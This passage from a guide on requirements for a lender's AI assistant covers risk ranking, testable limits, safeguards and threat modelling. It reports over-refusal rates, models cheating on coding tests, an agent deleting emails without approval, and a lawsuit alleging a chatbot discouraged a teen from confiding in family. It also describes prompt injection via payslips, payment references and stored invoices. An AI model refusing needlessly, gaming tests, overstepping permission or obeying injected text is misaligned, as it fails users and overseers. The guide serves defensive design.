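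The number of entries is therefore not evidence that a list is complete. The lender can sensibly use such a tool by writing its own lists first, then asking the model which people and hazards are missing, and having a named person accept or reject each suggestion with a reason. The same applies to narrower tools such as Privy, which helps teams look for privacy risks.

### Five hazards at the lender

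The lender's full list would be longer, but these five include one for each concern:

| Concern | Who could lose what | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A borrower pays late and loses a good credit record | The assistant gives a payment date that differs from the contract | Every date and rate the assistant gives matches the customer's contract |
| Security | The owner of a stolen payslip ends up with a fraudster's debt | Hidden text in an uploaded payslip raises the income that the assistant reports | Only figures that a human reader can see on a payslip enter the credit assessment |
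| Privacy | An applicant's partner loses control over who knows of a medical treatment | Any member of staff can open the bank statements in the logs | Only staff who handle a case can open its documents |
| Fairness | Applicants, more often from group B, lose loans they would have repaid | The model receives fortnightly incomes as monthly ones | Every income that reaches the model covers one month |
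| Explainability | A refused applicant loses the chance to correct an error | The refusal letter omits the income that the software used | Every refusal letter states that income and how to correct it |

In the last two rows, the constraint on letters also limits the harm when the constraint on incomes fails, because an applicant whose letter reads "monthly income: 1,500" can spot the fault that the form caused.

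### Ranking the hazards

No team can deal with every hazard at once, so teams usually rank them with a risk matrix, which multiplies a likelihood score by a severity score. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives an example with scales from 1 to 5. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 1%, and a score of 5 means a chance above 90%. A severity score of 1 means a mild inconvenience, and a score of 5 means a death or a loss of more than 10 million dollars.

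Suppose one borrower in 1,000 loses their home over a loan based on a misread payslip, and 95% of applicants have to type their postcode twice. The team scores each problem by multiplying severity by likelihood. Losing a home has a severity of 4 and a likelihood of 1, so it scores 4. Retyping a postcode has a severity of 1 and a likelihood of 5, so it scores 5 and ranks above losing a home.

The likelihood score also depends on whether the team assesses a single conversation or a longer period. If the assistant quotes a wrong interest rate in one conversation out of 1,000, the likelihood per conversation is 1 on this scale. Over a month with 50,000 conversations, at least one such error is practically certain, so the likelihood is 5.

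FMEA's third factor, difficulty of detection, can also hide serious problems. In the study by Nair and colleagues, bias against particular ethnic groups scored 5 for severity, 7 for likelihood and 3 for difficulty of detection. The product, 105, fell below the high-risk threshold of 125. Misunderstood training material scored 9 for severity and 8 for likelihood but only 1 for difficulty of detection, for a product of 72. The experts may have been right that staff would notice these problems, but a patient or an applicant may still be harmed before anyone corrects them.

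Ranking harms by the number of people affected puts small groups at a disadvantage. The *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal for assessing AI systems, includes this number in its risk index. Its lowest band runs from 1 to 10,000 people, which would cover everyone who applies to the lender in a month. In that band, a serious and likely harm is still rated high risk, but a moderate and unlikely one is rated low. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) gives the example of a health system that discriminates against people with a rare disease that only 5,000 people in a county have. Even if the harm affected all of them, it could look small relative to the county's population.

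The scores depend on what raters can imagine. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, cautions that severe outcomes may be easier to picture for security risks than for gradual social change. A lender's staff, for example, can probably picture a data theft more vividly than ten years of slightly worse credit for one neighbourhood.

A better rule is to rank hazards first by how badly they could hurt one person and how hard the harm is to undo, and then by the rate of harm in the worst-affected group. The total number of people affected breaks ties. A hazard that could make someone lose their home needs a safeguard even if it is rare. Past error rates do not predict attacks, so the team should assume a high rate until tests suggest otherwise. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a method for spotting harms before development, is more permissive, allowing that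 rare but severe errors might be acceptable for some product ideas. That may be true when the people who bear the risk also choose it and gain from it, but this is hardly the case for an applicant's partner.

The rule can leave more people harmed in total. Suppose the fault with fortnightly pay causes 100 wrongful refusals a month, 40 among the 8,000 applicants in group A and 60 among the 2,000 in group B. A second fault causes 150, spread evenly. The first affects 3% of group B and the second 1.5% of everyone, so the rule ranks the first fault higher. If the lender can repair only one this month, 50 more people are wrongly refused than under a ranking by totals. A team that finds this unacceptable can rank by totals instead, but it should record that group B will still be wrongly refused at six times group A's rate, and who accepted this.

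## Writing requirements that can be tested

The constraint "every date and rate the assistant gives matches the customer's contract" is only a draft requirement. A testable requirement specifies seven things: whose interest it protects, the situation it applies to, the measure, the population measured, the limit, the required level of certainty, and what happens when the product breaks the limit.

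The table applies this form to two sentences that often appear in planning documents. All the figures are invented.

| Part | "The assistant must be safe" | "The model must be fair" |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | Borrowers who rely on a date or rate from the assistant | Applicants in groups A and B who would repay a loan |
| Situation | A customer asks about an existing loan, in ordinary use | The software refuses an application automatically |
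| Measure | Share of conversations that leave the customer with a wrong date or rate | Share of applicants whom the software refuses but two loan officers, reading the full documents, would approve |
| Population | All conversations in a month in which the assistant gives a date or rate (about 5,000) | All applications in a quarter, counted separately for each group |
| Limit | At most 1 in 2,500, or two a month | At most 1 in 100 in each group, with a gap of at most half a percentage point |
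| Certainty | A product over the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test | The same, for each group |
| Consequence | The assistant shows the contract instead of answering, and the lender pays any late fees | Loan officers decide every refusal until the team finds the cause, and reopen that quarter's refusals |

Each column covers only part of the original sentence. "Safe" also has to cover loans that people cannot afford, and wrongful refusals are only one possible measure of fairness. The last row is easy to leave out, but without it the team has to decide what to do after the limit is broken, when those who want to keep the product running have a strong reason to call the limit too strict.

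Software architects have long used a similar form with six parts: an event, its source, the conditions, the component affected, the response, and a measure of the response. Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues adapted it to machine learning in *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (2024). Their example is an app that must identify flowers correctly at least 90% of the time in every section of a botanical garden.

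That form has no separate place to state how certain the result must be, which matters in another of their examples. The app must recognise blurred photographs as often as sharp ones, and the team checks this with a significance test. If the app passes whenever the test finds no significant difference, a team can make passing easier by using fewer photographs.

A language model can draft all seven parts in seconds. However, *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (2026) warns that such drafts may omit important constraints or add unsupported assumptions, so someone who knows lending has to check them.

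### What teams write in practice

Research from before 2025 mostly found gaps. *How mature is requirements engineering for AI-based systems?* (Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 126 studies published up to July 2023 and listed writing specifications among the most common challenges. Habibullah and Horkoff conducted ten interviews in 2021 and found few established ways to identify or measure quality requirements for machine learning.

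Newer interviews suggest that the problem persists. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 practitioners. Only three described putting fairness concerns into numbers or formal documents, though this count may be too low because some people didn't answer the question directly. Ten reported no official documentation of fairness requirements. The paper also cites a published example of a vague requirement, that a loan system must treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background", which, taken literally, would forbid a lender to look at income.

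Teams that build agents often write their requirements late. Cannavale and colleagues found that these requirements often become criteria for judging the agent's behaviour. One interviewee's team reviewed failed cases, added a requirement against unfounded confidence, and delayed the release. Another interviewee, on a small, well-defined project, wrote a simple specification at the start, and it stayed largely unchanged. Adding a requirement after a failure is sensible, but a team that sets every limit after seeing the results may approve whatever it has built.

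### Where limits come from

A limit can come from the law, the process the product replaces, the amount of harm people can tolerate, or what the technology can achieve.

If the law sets a number, the team has to meet it. The lender, for example, must keep its scoring system's logs for at least six months. But such numbers are rare. The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy without giving a figure. A legal minimum may also allow more harm than the lender is willing to accept.

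When the law doesn't set a numerical limit, a team can often base one on the old process. Suppose the lender's staff used to answer the same questions by telephone and gave a wrong date or rate in one call out of 500. A limit at that level is easy to defend, because customers would be no worse off on average. But the old process may have been poor or discriminatory, and many companies never measured it. Different employees also make different mistakes, whereas one model can repeat the same mistake to every customer with a certain type of contract.

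To set a limit by tolerable harm, the team works backwards from the consequences. The lender might find that each month it can trace and compensate two borrowers before a late payment damages their credit records. This method bases the limit on how people are affected, but the company is deciding how much harm others should bear, so it should at least ask some borrowers or a consumer organisation.

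A team can also build a prototype and set the limit at the level the prototype reaches. This avoids impossible demands, but the limit then describes what the product already does. One practitioner interviewed by Cannavale and colleagues aimed for a threshold "acceptable for the client", but an agent may harm people other than the client who pays for it.

The lender would do better to set the limit at the strictest number from the first three sources, then test whether the prototype can meet it. A limit based on the telephone record would be ten wrong answers a month in 5,000 conversations, but one based on tolerable harm would be two, so the limit is two. If the prototype cannot meet it, the lender can narrow what the assistant does, for example by having it show the contract, before considering a looser limit.

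Copying a score from a public benchmark is a weak alternative because its questions differ from those the lender's customers ask. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlated only weakly. Some benchmarks had more in common with others of the same format than with others on the same subject. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of 445 benchmark articles found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Benchmarks can still help the lender decide which models to try.

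### How measures go wrong

A measure can miss the concern it is meant to represent. One of the people Boufaied and colleagues interviewed said that a model was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%, but overall accuracy does not measure differences between groups. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes two checks: whether a measure covers the whole concept or only the part that is easy to measure, and whether it correlates with the outcome that matters. The lender's measure covers only wrong dates and rates, so it fails the first check if the assistant tells someone that skipping a payment is harmless. For the second check, the lender can test whether customers who received wrong dates pay late more often than other customers.

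People and models can also game a measure. An assistant that answers every question with "please read your contract" never gives a wrong date, so the lender needs a second requirement for the share of questions that the assistant answers usefully. Models sometimes cheat on tests too. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an experiment in which stricter instructions cut cheating on coding benchmarks from over 85% to as little as 1%. Even with stricter instructions, the team should read a sample of the answers that passed.

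An overall error rate can hide a higher rate in one group. The fault with fortnightly pay affects exactly 1 in 100 applicants overall, which would meet a limit on the overall rate. But the rate is 0.5% in group A and 3% in group B, so the product fails when the limit applies to each group.

Some limits are impossible to test. Suppose the lender allowed one wrong answer in a million conversations. It would need about three million conversations without an error to show this with the certainty in the table, which would take 50 years at 5,000 conversations a month. A limit is also impossible to test if nobody can observe the measure. The lender cannot count how many refused applicants would have repaid, so the fairness requirement uses the judgement of two loan officers. The officers may share a prejudice, so the lender should record its assumption that their judgement is fair.

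### Values that resist measurement

Critics of this approach object that dignity, respect and similar values cannot be written as testable requirements. CSIRO's *Verifiable RAI Requirement*, guidance from Australia's national science agency, tells teams to revise or remove any responsible-AI requirement they cannot verify, but it also acknowledges that human-centred values may be hard to quantify. A team that followed the advice literally could remove the requirements that matter most to the people affected.

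Teams can partly address this problem by testing procedures. The lender cannot measure whether it respects applicants when it refuses them, but it can require that every refused applicant has a right to appeal to a loan officer who can reverse the decision, and that 95% of appeals receive a reasoned answer within ten working days. Testers can submit appeals and time the replies.

The lender could meet this requirement by promptly rejecting every appeal, so it should also test appeals with planted wrongful refusals, as it does in its test of human oversight. Even then, an applicant who wins an appeal may feel humiliated. The lender should keep concerns like this on its list, marked as untested and assigned to a named person, because deleting them would make the list look complete when it isn't.

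### Dividing a limit among components

The limit of two wrong answers a month applies to the whole product, but engineers need to know how well each component has to work. In a later paper, Habibullah and Horkoff distinguish requirements on the training data, the algorithm, the model, its results and the wider system. The lender divides its limit among four components and aims for one wrong answer a month, which leaves some margin:

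| Component | Its own requirement | Wrong answers left per month |
|---|---|---|
| Model | At most 2 in 100 drafts contain a wrong date or rate | 100 |
| Software check | Compares each draft with the contract and stops 95 in 100 wrong ones | 5 |
| Human reviewer | Reads each draft before it goes out and catches 60 in 100 wrong ones | 2 |
| Interface | Shows the contract's terms beside the answer, so that half of customers notice an error | 1 |

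The multiplication is correct only if the components fail independently. Suppose a customer with two loans asks about one, and the model uses the contract for the other. The software checks the date against the same wrong contract, and the reviewer and the customer both see that contract too. If three of the 100 wrong drafts have this error, all three get through and the lender exceeds its limit. Yet each component could meet its own requirement when tested separately on all 100.

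Using language models to check each other carries the same risk. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was worth only about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so choosing a more accurate checker does not necessarily solve the problem. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's finding that the assumption of independence was also false for separately written versions of conventional programs. The team can use the division to plan, but it has to test the assembled product against the overall limit.

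### Prompts as partial specifications

If the lender buys the language model behind its assistant, it controls the model mainly through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Cannavale and colleagues found that this prompt often serves as the requirements document, although the practitioners disagreed about whether writing it was a requirements decision or a technical one.

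The prompt is part of the specification. It is incomplete, because nobody writes down everything the assistant should do, and the model might not follow the instructions it is given.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 requirements on three tasks, such as giving travel advice. In 41.1% of cases where the prompt omitted a requirement, the models still met it in at least 98% of outputs. They did well on omitted format requirements but much worse on conditional ones, such as warning about the weather. When the vendor updated the model, performance was nearly twice as likely to drop by a large amount on omitted requirements as on stated ones.

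Writing everything down did not solve the problem. The models followed requirements stated one at a time in 98.7% of cases, but when a prompt contained 19 at once, GPT-4o followed them in only 85.0%. Current models are stronger, so these figures are probably out of date, but adding instructions still lowers accuracy on the main task. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) found drops of 30% to 70% in all 16 image-reading models it tested when a system message was added. The size of the drop presumably depends on how demanding the message is, so the lender should measure it on its own payslips.

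Users can also ask for something the system prompt forbids. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, which followed the system prompt in 84.6% of such conflicts on average, with a wide gap between the best and worst.

Instructions can also disappear during a long conversation. When the text becomes too long for the model, software replaces the earlier part with a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without permission. The agent deleted no emails before the summary, but afterwards it deleted some without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. In wider tests, summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average. Storing the instructions separately raised the share kept to over 90%.

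These instructions came from users rather than system prompts, but the lender's customers also give instructions like "don't submit my application until I confirm". The lender should enforce that one in code, by disabling submission until the customer presses a button. Instructions that only the model can carry out, such as explaining a contract in plain language, stay in the prompt. The team then tests every requirement, whether or not it appears in the prompt, and repeats the tests after each change to the prompt or the model.

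### Linking each requirement to its hazard, test and owner

To know what to retest, the team needs a record of how the pieces connect, which engineers call traceability. The lender's entry for the assistant might read:

- **Hazard:** the assistant gives a payment date or rate that differs from the contract.
- **Requirement:** at most 1 in 2,500 conversations leave the customer with a wrong date or rate.
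- **Assumptions:** the contract database is up to date, and the software has picked the right loan.
- **Where the product implements it:** two lines of the system prompt, the software check, the review screen and the customer's screen.
- **Test:** questions about real contract types, including customers with two loans.
- **Owner:** the head of customer service, who can switch off the answers about dates and rates.

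The team can follow these links in either direction. It can start from the hazards to find those with no requirement, and requirements with no test. An engineer who wants to shorten the prompt can look up which requirement depends on a line before deleting it. Cannavale and colleagues recommend, for similar reasons, keeping every version of the prompt and tracing requirements into it.

The owner needs the authority to carry out the consequence in the seventh part of the requirement. If the head of customer service needs the sales director's permission to switch off the answers, the sales director is the real owner and should be named in the record.

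## Safety requirements for wrong or harmful outputs

A lender cannot sensibly require that its assistant is never wrong, because no language model could meet that requirement and no test could confirm it. It can limit how many customers an error reaches, forbid certain actions outright, and specify what happens when an error gets through:

- At most 10 conversations a month leave a customer with a wrong figure for what they owe.
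- The assistant never changes a payment that the customer has not confirmed.
- Within two working days of finding a wrong figure, the lender corrects it with the customer and refunds any fee it caused.

The payment rule is a hard limit, so the team may not trade it against other benefits. Ordinary code can enforce it, whatever the model produces. The limit of 10 is harder to meet because it depends on the model's answers.

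Safeguards can prevent a hazard, make it rarer, make it less likely to end in a loss, or make the loss smaller. Hong and colleagues looked for all four kinds of safeguard for their trail assistant and found 10 to 15 possible designs for each hazard, though some were impractical or too costly.

### Six safeguards and how they fail

The lender should first narrow the model's task. The software can look up the balance in the loan ledger and insert it into the reply, so the model only has to recognise the question and write the words around the figure. This works only if the ledger is correct and the software recognises every question about money owed. It fails when a customer asks "What will be left if I pay 200 today?", because the ledger does not contain that figure and the model may calculate it without the interest.

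The model can decline to answer questions outside the narrowed task. This requires it to detect which questions it would answer incorrectly, and often it cannot. It may also decline questions it could have answered correctly.

An output check compares each draft answer with a trusted source before the customer sees it. It works only if the source is right and the error is in a form the check can detect. A check that compares numbers will stop "you owe 1,250" if the ledger shows 1,520, but it will miss a false statement like "you have nearly paid it off". It can also block correct answers, for example when the customer asked about last month's balance and the check uses the current one.

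Asking for confirmation can catch errors that the customer is able to notice, such as when the assistant is about to move a payment to 15 March and the customer said 5 March. It works only if the customer reads the question and knows the right answer. It does not protect someone who asked what they owe because they did not know, and people who see the same button ten times tend to press it without reading.

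Handing over to a person works only if someone is available and has enough time, information and authority to do better than the model. There may be nobody available at night, and an employee who sees only the assistant's summary may repeat its mistake.

The last safeguard is to make actions reversible, for example by holding a changed payment for 24 hours so the customer can cancel it. This works only if somebody notices in time and the lender can undo the harm. The lender can return money it collected by mistake, but it cannot restore a flat that a tenant lost because the rent payment bounced. It also cannot take back a wrong answer, so it needs to know who received one.

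### What a check costs in good answers

If the assistant misstates what a customer owes in 0.5% of its 50,000 monthly conversations, it makes 250 errors a month. An output check that catches 80% of these errors leaves 50. To meet the limit of 10, the check has to catch 240, or 96%.

The check also blocks some correct answers. If it blocks 3% of the 49,750 conversations with correct answers, about 1,490 customers a month do not get a good answer. That is seven or eight good answers lost for each error the check catches.

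Making the check stricter usually makes this worse. Suppose the stricter setting, which catches 96% of errors, blocks 8% of correct answers, or 3,980. It catches 40 more errors than the looser setting but blocks about 2,490 more correct answers, or 62 for each extra error caught.

The lender can block fewer correct answers by running the check only on conversations that mention an amount owed. If there are 10,000 of these, the check at the 80% setting blocks 3% of the 9,750 correct answers, about 290 instead of 1,490, and still catches 200 errors. The lender can also reduce errors by narrowing the task. If inserting the balance from the ledger cuts them from 250 to 50, the same check leaves 10, which just meets the limit.

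A second check that also caught 80% would reduce the 50 errors to 10, but only if the two checks failed independently.

### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The lender could have staff read the blocked drafts and release the good ones. In the original set-up, with the check running on every conversation, they would receive about 1,690 drafts a month: 200 wrong and 1,490 correct. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take about 85 hours. If the reviewers recognise 80% of the wrong drafts, they release the other 40. The lender recovers most of its good answers, but 90 customers a month receive a wrong figure, up from the 50 whose wrong drafts the check missed.

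Even 80% may be optimistic. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on classifying breast X-rays, each shown with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from 80% to 20%. Part of the gap exists because correct suggestions helped, and checking a balance against a ledger is much easier than reading an X-ray. But these were trained specialists doing their own job, so a lender has no good reason to assume that its reviewers will notice when a plausible draft is wrong.

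The lender's reviewers also have a tedious job, since only about one in eight drafts they see is wrong. It would help to have them look up the balance before the screen shows them the draft. The requirement should state a catch rate and a workload together, because a catch rate measured on a quiet afternoon does not apply to the busy end of the month. For example, it could say "reviewers reject at least 95 of 100 planted wrong drafts while handling 20 drafts an hour".

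### How often models refuse harmless requests

Models themselves also refuse some harmless requests, separately from the lender's checks. This is called over-refusal, and it seems to be fairly rare in everyday conversation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a test of three freely downloadable models on 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A language model graded the replies and counted refusals in 2.3% for Beam, 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the prompts may have deserved a refusal, so the over-refusal rates are probably lower. Still, a 2.3% refusal rate would affect 1,150 of the lender's conversations a month.

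The refusal rate depends heavily on subject and language. *HealMed* (2026) found outright refusals in 0.44% of GPT-4o's answers to medical questions across nine languages, but in 2% of its answers in Zulu. Models refuse far more often when a harmless prompt resembles a dangerous one. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 was given 12 harmless biology prompts five times each and refused 55 of the 60 times. A lender's customers may run into the same problem when they ask about fraud, stolen identities or how to avoid a payment.

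A team that finds too many refusals has to know whether they come from the provider's filter, which can stop a request before the model answers, or from the model itself. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the two separately for a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. Rewriting the system prompt would not change the filter, which caused about three quarters of these refusals. Counting refusals by searching replies for phrases such as "I can't help" is unreliable. This method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, against 20.9% when a grader judged the whole reply, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered.

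Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how much refusals hurt the company by measuring whether users carried on afterwards. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so old chat logs can serve as something close to an experiment. The study covered 15 models. In about half of those that the method could measure precisely, refusals made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to carry on. The others showed no clear effect. However, carrying on is a poor sign of satisfaction, because one model's refusals seemed to make users more likely to carry on, and Kireyev traced this to users retrying the request.

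### Training for safe partial answers

A model does not have to choose between a full answer and a refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained models to give as much help as its safety rules allow. During training, each reply receives a score from 0 to 1 for safety and another for helpfulness, and the reward is their product:

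reward = helpfulness × safety

A dangerous reply gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it scores low on helpfulness. A reply that withholds the dangerous details, explains why and offers a safe alternative can score well on both safety and helpfulness.

A test of the method compared two versions of a model that differed only in safety training, one trained to refuse and the other to give safe partial answers. External reviewers compared their replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five people judging each pair. They rated 90% of the partial-answer model's replies as safe, against 87% for the refusal model. They found the partial-answer model more helpful in 53% of comparisons, the refusal model more helpful in 30%, and the two tied in the rest. In a larger automated test on about 9,000 prompts, the partial-answer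 model was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for illicit help, though its unsafe replies tended to be less harmful.

This is good evidence that bare refusals are often unnecessary. However, it comes from the company that sells the models, and all the prompts touched on safety topics, so it does not show how often models refuse needlessly in everyday use. It also covers dangerous requests rather than false statements, and a partial answer about a loan is safe only if what it says is true.

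The lender can still apply the idea. When a customer asks "Can I skip April's payment?", the assistant can quote what the contract says about late payments, make clear that it cannot agree to a change, and offer a call with someone who can. It should not just reply "I can't advise on that". The lender might require that at most 1% of answerable questions end without the customer getting a usable answer or reaching a person. That allows about 500 such conversations a month, so a check that blocks 1,490 good answers fails the requirement unless most of those customers reach a person.

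### Choosing a model by how often it guesses

The choice of model decides how many errors the other safeguards have to deal with. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, measures how often they guess when they do not know. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, the current version of the test has 3,000 questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain the method. The questions ask for short facts from fields such as law, health and business, and the instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

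incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The formula excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it did not answer correctly, not that half of its answers were wrong.

In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The firm also publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, which is correct minus incorrect answers per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gives Claude Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which means about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions.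 The same arithmetic gives approximate figures for the others:

| Model | Correct per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 57% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. A lender that ranked models by the rate alone would wrongly place Opus 5.5 first.

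The test also allows no documents or search, whereas the lender's assistant reads contracts, which can make a large difference. In 2025, GPT-5 at its high setting had a rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39% on the test, so it answered about half of the questions wrongly. When OpenAI measured GPT-5's thinking version on real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing on, only 4.5% of its factual claims were incorrect. Browsing explains only part of the gap, because real users ask easier questions and the two measurements count different things. The test is also in English and does not weigh errors by the harm they do.

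The published rates can help the lender draw up a shortlist, but to choose from it, the lender needs a test with its own contracts. A different benchmark, also called *RefusalBench* (2025), shows how to build one. It pairs questions with documents, some of which the researchers altered so that the model should decline to answer. It separately counts how often the model declines when the document contains the answer and how often it answers when the document does not. The lender could take 400 questions about real contracts and, for half of the questions, delete the clause that contains the answer.

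A product team should repeat the test whenever the model or its settings change. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% to 51% when OpenAI moved to GPT-6 Astra. The rate rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 11% at its high reasoning setting but 4% at medium.

### Customers in distress and minors

Some people who write to a lender are desperate, and a wrong or cold reply can hurt them far more than it would hurt others. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide following months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their complaint alleges that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that the company's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nothing ended the conversations or alerted a person. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT repeatedly directed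 him to seek help. It acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and a month later it introduced parental controls that can notify parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress.

Refusing to talk to distressed customers is not a solution. Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, added a first-person statement of distress to harmless requests and left the requests themselves unchanged. The share that received no real answer rose from 5.7% to 22.9% in one small model, Qwen3-8B, and from 18.2% to 21.4% in another, Llama-3.1-8B. In one example, the reply offered reassurance and ignored the question. Larger models may behave differently, but the test is cheap to copy. The lender adds four requirements:

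- On 300 pairs of loan questions, with and without a sentence such as "I'm panicking about this", the share without a usable answer differs by at most two percentage points.
- When a message suggests that someone may harm themselves, the assistant immediately shows a crisis line that is open at all hours, stops any reminder about payments and alerts a trained employee, who replies within five minutes during staffed hours.
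- The software misses at most 1 in 100 such messages in a test set that includes indirect wording and conversations of more than 100 messages.
- Anyone who says they are under 18 cannot start a loan application through the assistant, and the lender checks every applicant's age before it pays out a loan.

The age check works only if the identity document belongs to the applicant, and it does not protect a teenager who only chats and never mentions their age. The rules on distress therefore have to apply to everyone.

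Here the lender can accept many false alarms in order to miss fewer people in danger, provided that it hires enough staff to answer the alerts. If the software wrongly reacts to 0.5% of conversations, 250 customers a month will see a crisis number after writing something like "this interest rate is killing me". At ten minutes per alert, staff would spend about 42 hours a month on these false alarms.

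## Security requirements against attackers

A check that stops 96% of accidental errors may stop very few deliberate attacks, because an attacker can keep changing the input until it gets through. Security requirements therefore start with threat modelling, in which teams work out what an attacker wants and what they can reach.

### Threat modelling in four questions

A threat model is a written account of the attacks a product must withstand. To write one, the team diagrams how data moves through the product, then asks what is worth protecting, who might attack it, where untrusted input enters, and what the product is allowed to do.

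*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) names two things to protect in an agent built on a language model: the data it can reach and the actions it can take. In the lender's first design, the assistant can look up customer records, pass an income to the scoring model, change a payment date and send messages.

The attacker may be an applicant who wants a larger loan than their income supports, a fraudster with stolen documents, or a thief who wants customer data to sell. A customer-service team easily overlooks the applicant. *FraudBench* (2026) tests banking agents against customers who are themselves the attackers. The team should assume that attackers know how the product works and can try as often as they like.

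Untrusted material enters through uploaded documents, chat messages, payment references, stored material, and bought models and software libraries. For example, anyone can send an applicant one cent with a message in the payment reference, and that message will appear in the bank statement that the honest applicant uploads. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that stores a manipulated invoice on Monday and pays the attacker on Tuesday, when the user refers back to it.

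The team then pairs every entry point with every action. Lecture slides from UT Austin call the entry point an untrusted source and the action a dangerous sink. With five entry points and four actions, the lender has 20 pairs to examine, which takes an afternoon. For each pair, the team writes a requirement or records who accepted the risk.

### Lists of known attacks

STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in the 1990s, helps a team notice kinds of attack it has missed. The name comes from the initials of six categories:

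| Category | Example at the lender |
|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | A fraudster applies with a stolen payslip |
| Tampering | Hidden text in a payslip raises the income that the assistant reports |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | A customer denies having moved a payment, and the log does not show who confirmed it |
| Information disclosure | The assistant gives one customer's record to another |
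| Denial of service | Someone uploads thousands of long documents, and the assistant stops answering |
| Elevation of privilege | Text in a document gets the assistant to use a function meant for staff |

STRIDE predates language models and does not describe attacks on them, but MITRE ATLAS does. This public catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE groups techniques for attacking AI systems by attack stage and includes case studies. One technique is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false records in the training data so that the lender's scoring model learns to approve applications that fit a certain pattern. Another is extracting training data from a model, which is mainly a privacy problem.

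OWASP, a community of software security specialists, publishes ranked lists of risks. OWASP (2026) based its current list for language-model applications on thousands of real incidents and linked the entries to ATLAS. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency" (giving a system more power than it needs). OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents, which adds risks that arise when a system acts by itself, such as misuse of its tools and false entries in its stored memory. The lender needs both lists because its assistant answers questions and also changes payments. It should not copy their order, since the ranking reflects many products unrelated to loans.

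The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity from CEN-CENELEC requires the provider to work through and document circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, in that order. Its aim is an appropriate level of resilience, since no provider can eliminate every risk.

### Prompt injection in the lending assistant

Suppose the lender's first design uses one language model for everything, so the model that reads the uploaded document can also look up any customer's record. An instruction hidden in the document could get the model to fetch another customer's record and include it in the reply. The UT Austin slides cite a real example, EchoLeak, a flaw through which a single email could make Microsoft Copilot send out files.

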